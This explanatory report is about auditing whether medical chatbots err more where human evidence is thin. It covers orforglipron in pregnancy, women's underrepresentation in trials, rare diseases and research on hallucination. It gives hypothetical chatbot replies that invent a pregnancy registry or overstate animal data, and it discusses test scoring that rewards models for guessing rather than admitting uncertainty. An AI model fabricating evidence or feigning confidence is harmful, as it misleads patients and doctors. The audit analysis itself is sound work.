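# Measuring whether medical AI is less reliable where the human evidence is thin

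## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and patients and doctors now ask them medical questions. The evidence is far better for some of those questions than for others, partly because trials long left out many women and nearly all pregnant patients. Evidence is thin when the studies behind an answer are few, weak or unrepresentative. Auditors of medical AI want to know whether models make more errors on questions with thin evidence, or express more confidence than the evidence supports.

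### One new pill in early pregnancy

In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved orforglipron, a weight-loss pill that Eli Lilly sells as Foundayo. Suppose a woman has taken it for several months, learns that she is six weeks pregnant, and asks a chatbot whether the pill has harmed the fetus.

Nobody can tell her yet. According to the FDA-approved label, there are no adequate and well-controlled studies of the drug in pregnancy. In the animal studies it describes, the fetuses of pregnant monkeys showed no effects, but the mothers' exposure stayed below that of a person on the highest dose, because larger doses affected the mothers' weight too much. In one rabbit study, two fetuses had malformations at 14 times the human exposure; a second study found nothing at up to six times. The drug has no pharmacological activity in rabbits, so neither result can reveal harm from its intended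 action.

There are almost no human data on orforglipron in pregnancy. Lilly explains on a page for clinicians, *Can Foundayo (orforglipron) be used in pregnant or nursing women*, that its two main weight-loss trials excluded pregnant women and required contraception, but 14 women on the drug and 4 on placebo still reported pregnancies. The page does not give the outcomes, but so few pregnancies would reveal little about the risk of birth defects anyway. According to the label, the background risk of a major birth defect in the general US population is 2–4%. If the drug doubled a 3% risk to 6%, and all 14 pregnancies ended in a birth, the chance of seeing no major birth defects would still be 0.94 to the power of 14, or about 42%.

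The FDA's *NDA Approval*, the letter that cleared the drug for sale, requires Lilly to do the missing research by setting up a registry that follows pregnancies exposed to the drug and running a second pregnancy study with a different design. The registry's final report is due in June 2038 and the second study's in September 2035.

A chatbot could get the evidence right by telling the woman that no adequate human studies exist, describing the animal findings and their limits, mentioning the background risk, and advising her to stop the pill and speak to her doctor. The advice to stop is firm even though the risk is uncertain. Under the drug's label, doctors should discontinue it once they recognise a pregnancy, because weight loss offers a pregnant patient no benefit. If the chatbot said only that nobody knows the risk, it would leave out the advice she can act on.

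A medical AI could also invent evidence. "A registry of 1,200 exposed pregnancies found no rise in birth defects" sounds like an ordinary medical sentence, but no such registry exists. Lilly had until October 2026 to submit even a draft protocol for one.

Or it could reply that early exposure is safe because the drug did no harm in pregnant monkeys. The monkey result is real, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A reply that the drug causes birth defects, based on two rabbit fetuses, would be overconfident in the other direction. A grader can catch the invented registry by searching for it, but catching the overconfident replies requires comparing the strength of each claim with the strength of the studies behind it, which takes more skill and leaves more room for graders to disagree.

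### How many people ask chatbots about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults. Of those surveyed, 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 18% to get information they feel uncomfortable talking about. Among those who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and 48% find it somewhat helpful.

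KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found in its May survey that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In the same survey, 44% were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI. Monthly users were more confident than the rest (69% against 51%), but the survey did not test whether they were better at it. There is reason to doubt that they were, because many patients lack the background to check a medical answer (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*).

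The companies' own counts are larger because they cover the world. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day, and about 200 million each week, or one in four of its 800 million regular users. By July, the weekly figure had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI does not explain in either document how it decides that a message concerns health, so part of the rise may come from a change in counting.

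The American Medical Association questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use", and includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Of the physicians surveyed, 72% had brought AI into their own practice, much of it for paperwork. But 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Research summaries are where a doctor would encounter an invented or overstated study.

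The AMA also asked doctors which of nine tasks they would want their patients to use AI for. Questions about medicines and side effects ranked first, with 68% in favour at least sometimes. Doctors seem to regard these questions as routine, and for an old and well-studied drug they mostly are. The question about orforglipron belongs to the same survey category. None of these surveys groups health questions by the strength of the evidence behind them, so nobody has a figure for how many concern topics with thin evidence.

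### What the terms mean

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as the invented registry or the flat verdict that the pill is safe. Kim and colleagues use a wider definition that includes any misleading medical content. Only the wider definition covers a reply that mentions the healthy monkeys but omits how low their doses were, because every statement in that reply is true and supported, but the reply still misleads the reader. Two auditors could therefore count different numbers of hallucinations in the same answers, so a hallucination rate means little unless the auditor publishes the definition.

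*Stated confidence* is the degree of certainty expressed in a model's answer, as a number or in words. It applies to a particular claim. When evidence is thin, a model can reasonably put 95% on "no adequate human studies exist" but should put far less on "this pill raises the risk of birth defects". An auditor who asks only "how confident are you?" will not know which claim the number describes.

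*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

*Abstention* covers two behaviours that an auditor should record separately. A model may decline to answer ("I can't give medical advice"), or it may say that the answer is not known. In the orforglipron case, saying that the answer is not known is correct and informative, while declining to answer gives the woman no new information.

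*Retrieval* means giving a model documents from a search before it answers. It matters most for recent information. A model whose training text ended in 2025 has, at best, the published trial results for orforglipron, and it needs a search to find the drug's label. Kim and colleagues found that search reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them, though they tested models from early 2025 and earlier, and current models are much better.

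*Evidence certainty* is a judgement about studies, not about any model. Reviewers who pool medical research commonly rate it on a four-level scale called GRADE.

| GRADE level | What the reviewers believe |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the studies' estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could differ substantially |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate |
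| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate |

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for faults such as bias, small numbers or conflicting results, and for *indirectness*, which means that the people in the studies differ from the people the question concerns. Each rating applies to one outcome. The same drug can have high-certainty evidence that it reduces weight in adults with obesity and almost none about its effects on a fetus, so an auditor has to grade each question rather than each drug or disease.

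### Three situations under one name

"Thin evidence" runs together situations that call for different tests.

**Nobody knows the answer to some questions**, such as how orforglipron affects a human fetus. The answer key, which is the set of reference answers a grader uses to mark the model, cannot state the true risk, but it can accurately state what researchers have and have not studied. A reply passes if it matches that account, invents nothing and claims no more than the studies support. Such a key goes out of date. The first interim report from the pregnancy registry is due in June 2028, and after that "there are no human data" may be wrong.

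**The answer is known, but few people have written it down.** Fourteen women became pregnant while taking orforglipron in the two main trials, according to a Lilly page that cites the company's unpublished data. Much of what specialists know about rare diseases is probably also recorded in few places, scattered over case reports that few other texts repeat. OpenAI's January document profiles a user with a rare autoimmune clotting disease who had ChatGPT gather studies, trials and case reports for an appeal against his insurer, which he won. His case shows that people use chatbots for such searches, but not how often the searches go wrong, because companies pick their success stories.

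A firm answer exists here, so the auditor can run an ordinary accuracy test and count "nobody knows" as a mistake. The test is worth running twice, once with the model unaided and once with the right document supplied. If the errors disappear when the model has the document, it had lacked the fact. If they persist, it is misreading the document, and a better search tool will not help.

**The answer is widely written down, but it comes from studies of people unlike the patient.** This case is the hardest of the three to notice, because the model has plenty of text to draw on and the reply reads well. In the two orforglipron trials, 33 of the patients who took the drug (about 1%) were 75 or older. When an 80-year-old asks a model which side effects to expect, almost every figure it can offer comes from younger adults.

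Borrowed figures can mislead, as the same label shows for hair loss. Between 4% and 5% of patients on the three main doses reported it, but the rate was 7% among women and 0.9% among men, so the overall figure describes neither sex. Readers can see this only because the trials included both sexes. When a group was missing from the trials, its members get the average for everyone else, and nobody can check how well it fits them.

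Paired cases suit this situation. Each pair presents the same case twice and changes only one patient attribute, such as a woman's age from 45 to 80. The answer key has to specify in advance whether the answer should change, because sometimes it should not. The FDA found no overall difference in safety or effectiveness between patients over 65 and younger ones, so an auditor who penalised every pair of identical answers would mark correct answers wrong. For the 80-year-old, a good reply might keep the same figures and add that very few people of that age took part.

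If an auditor pools all of these questions into one score, the result can be nearly meaningless. A model that replies "there is not enough evidence" to everything would do well on the questions that nobody can answer and fail every question whose answer is in a case report. With equal numbers of each, it would score about 50%. A model that answered the case-report questions correctly but made up answers to the unanswerable ones might get the same score.

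### A high error rate and a rising one

Suppose an auditor tests two models on questions about pregnancy, where the evidence is thin. Model A gets 20% wrong and model B gets 12% wrong. B is the better model to ask about pregnancy, but the auditor can't tell from these results whether thin evidence has anything to do with the errors, so he also tests both models on a well-studied area. A gets 20% wrong again, so it is equally unreliable in both areas. B gets only 4% wrong, which means it makes three times as many errors where the evidence is thin. A hospital that had checked B only on common conditions in well-studied patients would have expected it to get 4% of the pregnancy questions wrong.

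Only a comparison between strata (groups of questions that share a level of evidence or a patient population) can show whether medical AI is less reliable where evidence is thin. A study that reports errors in 30% of answers about a rare disease is useful, but without a comparison group it can't show whether that rate is unusually high. Errors may not be more common where evidence is thin. For example, a model that hedges heavily whenever pregnancy comes up might make fewer false claims there than elsewhere.

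The same comparison applies to confidence. If B's stated confidence averages 95% in both strata while its accuracy drops from 96% to 88%, users can't tell from its confidence that it is less accurate where the evidence is thin.

An error about a well-studied topic is usually a wrong fact, while an error about a question nobody has answered is a claim that goes beyond the studies. An auditor who compares the two error rates may therefore be comparing different kinds of mistake, and the gap between them could come from the grading. Larger samples would not fix this. One way to address it is to ask the same question in both areas, such as "what have studies in humans shown about this drug in pregnancy?", first about a drug with decades of pregnancy registries and then about orforglipron, which has almost no such research. In both cases the correct answer describes the existing research, however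 little there is, so the grader can apply the same rules.

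## How medical evidence came to be thin for women, pregnancy and rare diseases

Many older trials left out women because regulators and drug companies wanted to protect unborn children. Rare diseases have small trials, or none, mainly because they have few patients. An auditor who knows this history can predict where a model's sources will be weak. Those areas cover much less than the whole of women's health.

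### Thalidomide, DES and the 1977 guideline

In the late 1950s, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative that also relieved morning sickness. It caused severe limb deformities in thousands of babies. From the 1940s, doctors also prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage, and they continued after a controlled trial in 1953 found that it did not work. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it.

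Most of this harm happened in ordinary medical practice, but it changed research. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, investigators became reluctant to enrol women because they feared injuries and lawsuits. In 1977 the FDA issued a guideline that excluded women of childbearing potential from phase 1 trials, which first give a drug to a few people to find a safe dose, and from early phase 2 trials, which test it on more patients. The exclusion covered every premenopausal woman physically able to become pregnant, even if she used contraception. These women could join after animal studies had checked for reproductive harm and there was some evidence that the drug worked.

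The guideline was advice, but companies had good reason to treat it as a rule. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explained that no lawyer would recommend ignoring it, because a court might take it as the standard of care for researchers. According to the FDA's history of the policy, women's health groups argued that the guideline also discouraged companies from enrolling women in later-phase trials. There were concerns that it kept out women with life-threatening diseases too, although it explicitly exempted them.

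Companies settle much of what they know about dosing in the early phases. For 16 years they did that work largely on men.

### The reversal of 1993

The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 required the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the US, to include women in every project it funded. According to *Sex Distribution of Clinical Trial Participants* (Kaplan, Song and colleagues, 2025), the only exceptions were research that could harm women's health and questions where sex made no difference.

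The FDA, which regulates drug companies, dropped its restriction in July of the same year. It also formalised its expectation that companies would enrol both sexes and analyse their results by sex, according to NIH's notice to researchers, *Food and Drug Administration Guideline for the Study and Evaluation* (1993). David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, had said in March that the agency wanted trials to include enough women to reveal differences in how a drug works, but was not asking for many new studies (Los Angeles Times, *FDA to Change Drug Research Policy on Women*). Neither change brought pregnant women into ordinary drug trials. Women who could become pregnant could now take part, but they typically had to use contraception and take pregnancy tests.

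Trial practice changed slowly. In the late 1990s, Oncology News International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don't Include Women* reported that about a quarter of some 4,000 recent trials examined still excluded women of childbearing age solely because they might become pregnant. In 2000 the FDA gave itself the power to halt trials that excluded patients with life-threatening diseases for this reason (BioCentury, *New FDA rule on clinical trial subjects*, 2000).

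### Withdrawn drugs and the zolpidem dose

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed ten prescription drugs that had been withdrawn from the US market since 1997. Its report, *Drug Safety* (January 2001), concluded that eight of them posed greater health risks for women than for men.

The audit does not prove that trials without women let dangerous drugs through. Four of the eight drugs may have harmed more women because doctors prescribed them to more women, according to *Most Drugs Withdrawn in Recent Years Had Greater Risk for Women*, a summary of the audit. The other four harmed more women even though both sexes used them widely, which suggests a difference in how women respond. In July 2001, GAO's *Women's Health* reported that women were a majority of participants in the new drug applications it examined, and that every application's main trials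 included enough women to show whether the drug worked in them, though women were still scarce in the small early safety studies.

Zolpidem, a sleeping pill, is the usual example of what can go wrong when companies neglect sex differences in dosing. In 2013 the FDA halved the recommended dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for the standard tablet, because women clear the drug more slowly and so have more of it in their blood when they drive the next morning. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, present the cut as roughly two decades late. They attribute the delay partly to crash reports that left too much uncertain, including the dose, when the driver took it and what else she had taken.

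Others doubt that the cut was justified. The difference in blood levels is fairly well established. Boggs, in *Gender difference in zolpidem pharmacology has clinical consequences*, describes a small study by David Greenblatt and colleagues in which 11 women had consistently higher concentrations than 13 men, and mentions at least four earlier studies that found slower clearance in women. But a higher concentration in the blood doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk of crashing. *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) reviews the drug's side effects and its effects on driving as well as its blood levels, and disputes the FDA's case. Too low a dose also carries a risk, because a woman may get up exhausted and drive anyway.

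The dose on the US label for women is 5 mg, so a model that gives that dose is correct. If its answer also includes, as fact, the claim that women on 10 mg have more crashes, the answer is overconfident, because specialists still debate that claim.

### Women's share of participants, field by field

The percentage of women in a trial is hard to interpret unless we know what percentage of patients with the condition are women. According to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*, women made up 18% of participants in the main trial of a new drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and 89% in the trials of a new drug for acute pain.

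The *participation-to-prevalence ratio* makes that adjustment by dividing women's share of the participants by their share of the patients. If women are 30% of participants and 50% of patients, the ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.8 as underrepresentation and anything above 1.2 as overrepresentation.

*Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* (Rivera, Magalong and colleagues, 2025) calculated the ratio for 1,079 trials of heart and metabolic conditions, which together had 1.4 million participants.

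| Condition | Women's share of US patients | Median ratio across trials |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 65% | 0.59 |
| Coronary heart disease | 43% | 0.66 |
| Stroke | 57% | 0.74 |
| Heart failure | 45% | 0.80 |
| High blood pressure | 49% | 0.82 |
| Diabetes | 44% | 0.90 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 57% | 1.30 |
| Obesity | 51% | 1.44 |

These ratios depend heavily on the estimate of who has the disease. If women were 50% of patients with atrial fibrillation instead of 65%, the same trials would have a ratio of about 0.77. The median also gives a trial of 50 people the same weight as a trial of 5,000. In pulmonary hypertension, the median trial overrepresented women, but women were only 28% of all participants, presumably because some of the larger trials enrolled mostly men.

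More importantly for an auditor, the ratio measures representation, not the amount of evidence. Coronary heart disease has one of the worst ratios in the table, but its trials enrolled more than 48,000 women, while a rare disease could have a perfect ratio with six women and six men.

Outside cardiology, women's representation in trials varies. Zaaijer and Groen compared enrolment with disease burden in 191 groups of participants from trials supporting drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2023, excluding rare diseases and conditions specific to one sex. Women were underrepresented in 33.5% of the groups and overrepresented in 23%. In the remaining 43.5%, a statistical test detected no difference, which is more likely in a small trial than in a large one.

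Plaque psoriasis trials were among those that underrepresented women most. Women are about 54% of patients but were about 30% of participants. Zaaijer and Groen suspect that pregnancy is again the reason, because the disease often begins in women's late teens and some drugs for autoimmune disease cause birth defects. In trials for complicated urinary tract infections, women were on average 50% of participants, though they were 76% of patients. Women were overrepresented in migraine trials, making up 84–89% of participants but 68.5% of patients.

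The studies disagree most about cancer. Zaaijer and Groen found enrolment in line with disease burden in 10 of 12 trials of cancers that affect both sexes. Steinberg, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Female Enrollment and Participant Sex by Burden of Disease*, had examined 20,020 US trials and ranked cancer as the field where women were most underrepresented. They used a broader set of trials and a different measure of burden, years of healthy life lost. But the gap they found was small. Women made up 42.9% of participants and bore 46.5% of the burden, a ratio of 0.92, which would count as adequate representation in the table above.

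### The argument that underrepresentation is overstated

Kaplan and colleagues argue most directly against a general shortage of women in trials. They counted 27,218 phase 3 trials (large trials that test whether a treatment works) registered between 2000 and 2024. Of these, 3.3% enrolled only men and 9.4% enrolled only women. Most of the men-only trials concerned conditions such as prostate disease and haemophilia. Among trials of conditions that affect both sexes, 95.3% included both.

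This is good evidence that phase 3 trials rarely exclude women outright, but weaker evidence that they include enough women, because a trial with 5% women counts as including both sexes. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that many common drugs were approved based on older trials that overrepresented men. But Steinberg and colleagues counted participants and found that about half were women overall.

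The remaining shortage of women is concentrated in certain fields, as the ratios show, and in early-phase trials. In Steinberg and colleagues' data, the median share of women was 42.9% in phase 1 and 51.7% in phase 3. Medical Xpress' *Are women really under-represented in clinical trials?* (2018) describes a review of 38 commonly prescribed drugs with 185,479 participants, which found no significant underrepresentation overall, although women were only 22% of participants in phase 1. Researchers can therefore have plenty of evidence that a drug works in women but much less about how women's bodies process different doses.

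Even if a trial enrols 500 women and 500 men, a single combined result doesn't show whether the drug works equally well in both. Detecting a difference between the sexes as large as the drug's average effect takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting the average effect itself, and few trials are that big.

How thin the evidence is for women also depends on their age. The University of Liverpool's *Major UK clinical trials analysis finds new opportunities to drive medical breakthroughs* (2025) summarises a study of all 4,616 trials submitted to the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, between 2019 and 2023, 90% of which included both sexes. But only 33% of the trials approved in those years included women of childbearing potential, according to the MHRA's plan for women's health (2026). If both figures are right, many trials that admitted women admitted only those who could no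 longer become pregnant. A 30-year-old and a 65-year-old woman may therefore belong in different strata of an audit, even for the same drug.

### Why pregnancy is the widest gap

Of the 4,616 UK trials over five years, 1.1% (about 50) included pregnant women and 0.6% (about 28) included breastfeeding women. The MHRA now puts the share for pregnancy at under 1%. Some of the trials that include pregnant women will be about pregnancy itself, so probably even fewer test ordinary medicines in pregnant patients.

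US law allows drug trials in pregnant women, but federal rules known as Subpart B add conditions when the government funds the research. Where it makes scientific sense, researchers must first have results from animals and from women who are not pregnant. If a study offers no prospect of benefit to the woman or the fetus, the risk to the fetus must be minimal, and the study must seek important knowledge that researchers cannot get any other way. A trial of a blood pressure drug in pregnant women with high blood pressure can meet these conditions. But someone has to judge what counts as minimal risk, and a cautious ethics committee can avoid the question by leaving pregnant women out.

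Fear of liability also discourages companies from testing drugs in pregnancy. A woman who joins a trial can accept risks for herself, but she generally cannot sign away her child's right to sue, so a company that runs such a trial risks a lawsuit on the child's behalf. A company that doesn't can state on the label that there are no adequate human data, as Lilly does for orforglipron, and leave the decision to doctors and patients. Women still take medicines while pregnant, so the risk to the fetus remains, but nobody systematically records what happens.

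Trials alone could not close this gap even if every company wanted to run them. If a drug doubles the risk of a major birth defect from 3% to 6%, researchers would need about 750 exposed pregnancies and 750 unexposed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If it doubles the risk of one specific defect that normally occurs in one birth in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 in each group, and no company is going to run a trial that large in early pregnancy.

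For this reason, Jardine and de Bruijn (2026), in *Towards improving the safety of medication use in pregnancy*, argue that observational studies may be the fastest and most effective way to fill the gap, but that researchers need better guidelines for them. Such studies use registries or health records to follow women who took a drug anyway. These women usually have an illness that other women don't, and the illness may also affect the baby. The dispute over paracetamol in pregnancy is largely about this problem. Because of it, many answers about birth defects will have a low GRADE rating even after researchers have studied thousands of pregnancies.

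Regulators are trying to change the default of excluding pregnant and breastfeeding people from trials. In May 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, published a draft guideline called E21. The MHRA explained in its consultation on the draft that pregnant and breastfeeding people should in principle be eligible for trials. A presentation by de Vries of the European Medicines Agency describes this as a shift from "exclude unless" to "include unless".

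E21 is not yet in force. The ICH reported "good progress" on it in June 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, but GMP Compliance does not expect the final version until early 2028 (*EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*). Trials designed under it would then take years to produce results. They should help most with questions that a trial of a few hundred women can answer, such as whether a dose needs to change in the third trimester.

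### Why trials in rare diseases are small or absent

In the US, a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people, but many rare diseases affect far fewer. A condition that affects one person in a million has about 340 patients in the country. If a new drug raised the share of patients who improve from 30% without treatment to 50%, which would be a large effect, a standard randomised trial would need about 93 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is 186 people, more than half of everyone in the US with the disease. Some of the 340 will be undiagnosed, and others will live far from any trial centre or be too ill to travel.

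Small markets used to discourage companies from developing drugs for rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 introduced tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for these drugs, and companies now develop many of them. Half of the 46 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025 were for rare diseases.

The studies behind them are often tiny. At least eight of the 23 had fewer than 100 participants in their main trials, according to the FDA's report. Elamipretide, a treatment for an inherited muscle and heart disease called Barth syndrome, had 12, while a new cholesterol drug approved in the same year had 2,322. With only 12 patients, a side effect that affects one person in ten has a 28% chance of not appearing at all. If a model describes such a drug as "well tolerated in trials", the description is true but gives very little information.

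The usual estimate is that about 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment, and counts of rare diseases range from 6,000 to 10,000. Both numbers are rough, partly because splitting one disease into several genetic subtypes raises the total without adding patients. A disease with no approved drug may still have a treatment, since doctors often prescribe drugs approved for something else, relying on case reports, small series of patients and the experience of a few specialists. An auditor can therefore use a list of approvals to check the answer "no approved treatment exists", but not the answer "no treatment exists".

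Rare diseases also differ in how much evidence exists about them. Haemophilia and cystic fibrosis meet the legal definition of rare, but researchers have studied them for decades and run many trials. Questions about them may work better as controls than as test cases.

### Women's health is not uniformly thin

Some of the best-studied questions in medicine are about women, so it would be a mistake for an auditor to treat a whole set of questions on women's health as the stratum with thin evidence.

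Some areas of women's health, including contraception and breast cancer, have been studied extensively. Millions of women have used the pill since 1960, and researchers have followed tens of thousands of them for decades to measure its effects on blood clots, cancer and death. In 2023 the US National Cancer Institute spent $542 million on breast cancer research and $258 million on prostate cancer research. Zaaijer and Groen count about 11 new drugs for breast cancer between 2015 and 2023 and about four for prostate cancer, although the two diseases have similar numbers of new cases in the US. Across all the drugs in their study, there were about 1.5 times as many approvals for conditions that mainly affect women as for conditions that mainly affect men.

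A single score for women's health would average these topics with new drugs in pregnancy, and might look no different from the score for men's health. The auditor should sort the questions by the studies behind each answer before considering the patient's sex. In osteoporosis, for example, men are about 18% of US patients, but both trials that Zaaijer and Groen examined enrolled only women, so men are the group with thin evidence.

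## Why a model could fail where evidence is thin

Language models learn from text, and the amount of text on a topic may not match the strength of the evidence. Magazines have written about vitamin supplements for decades based on weak studies, while one good genetic study can settle the cause of an inherited disease that hardly anyone writes about. Thin evidence can therefore lead to errors in more than one way.

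When a model fails where evidence is thin, the likely cause is that the text containing the answer is rare, describes other kinds of patients, or is out of date, or that nobody knows the answer. Giving the model the right document should fix errors from rare or outdated text, but it can't help when nobody has run the studies needed to answer the question.

### Rare text

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to make each passage of text more probable. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents moves those numbers the same way 10,000 times. But if a fact appears in only one case report, later adjustments may undo its effect, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

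In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each of thousands of questions, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts were rough, since only 33% of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question.

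Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because only the training text changed, not the questions.

BLOOM is old, and newer models recall far more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 mostly obscure factual questions to four leading models from late 2025, which got between 37% and 71% right. But rare facts probably remain a weak point. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that finds a relevant document in a model's own training data and supplies it with the question. This substantially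 improved accuracy on questions with few related documents. The information was already in the training data, so the model had failed to store or recall it.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training datasets and found that facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

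*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) also gives a mathematical argument for expecting errors on rare facts. The argument concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots. It covers only *arbitrary* facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or the number of women who became pregnant in the orforglipron trials.

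Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we delete one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that person's birthday. By similar reasoning, if we collected one more statement from the same sources, there would be about a 20% chance that the person's birthday was not already in the text. The share of statements whose fact appears only once is therefore an estimate of how much is missing from the text.

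A calibrated base model reproduces the proportions of the text it was trained on, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will be missing from that text. Almost all of these will be wrong, because the model has no information about which of the 365 possible dates is right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They proved that, with at least 99% probability:

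error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training statements and *δ* measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, the formula gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18% of answers wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90, and the formula would be uninformative because the minimum error rate would be negative.

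The errors come from facts that were missing from the training data, so a model could perfectly recall every fact that appeared there once and still reach the 18%.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real text violates both assumptions, which would tend to produce more errors. But the proof also assumes that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help answer another, and in medicine it often does. A new drug probably shares many side effects with older drugs of the same class, so a model can make a good guess about a drug it has little text on. The formula is also useless for yes-or-no questions, where *w* is 1 and the second term is therefore 2.

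The assumption about calibration matters most for chatbots. Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model assigns to text, not the confidence it states in words. Further training usually makes models less calibrated, which raises *δ* and weakens the bound. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact would make no errors but would be badly calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately making models less calibrated. They also found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, so an auditor can't predict a chatbot's error rate by counting rare facts.

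### Why models still guess

Chatbots still make these errors even though a model can avoid them by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

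In an experiment in the 2026 paper, each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change, but one who deducted a point for each wrong answer would adopt it, because GPT-5's average score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

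The experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard. It doesn't show how much such scores influenced the models that companies released, though they probably had some influence. If these scores encourage guessing, the effect should be largest on questions where the model has little relevant information.

An auditor can remove this incentive to guess by stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%.

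### Medical tests of the rare-text explanation

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) compared three mental disorders that differ in how much researchers have written about them. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each disorder, a general one and one on digital treatments such as apps. They searched for all 176 works it cited and could not find 35.

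| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, digital treatments | Invented, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Depression is by far the best studied of the three disorders, so its low rate of invented citations fits the rare-text explanation. The figures for digital treatments fit less well. More than 100 trials have tested these treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Yet GPT-4o invented a larger share of citations for binge eating disorder than for body dysmorphic disorder.

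This could easily be chance, because there was only one review for each combination of disorder and topic. The significance tests treated the 176 citations as independent, although citations in the same review probably aren't, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The prompt also asked for at least 20 citations, which may have led GPT-4o to invent some where there was little to cite. GPT-4o worked without retrieval and is an old model, so its rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

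The experiment also does not test the mathematical argument. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in many places, including indexes, CVs and the reference lists of other papers. Few should appear only once in the training text, so invented citations probably have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store titles.

Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check more than whether the links work, because 21 of the 33 invented citations with a DOI (a permanent link to a publication) linked to a real but unrelated article. Real citations often had errors too. For depression, 41 of 64 were fully correct, compared with 10 of 34 for body dysmorphic disorder. The paper's abstract misprints the second figure as 20 of 34.

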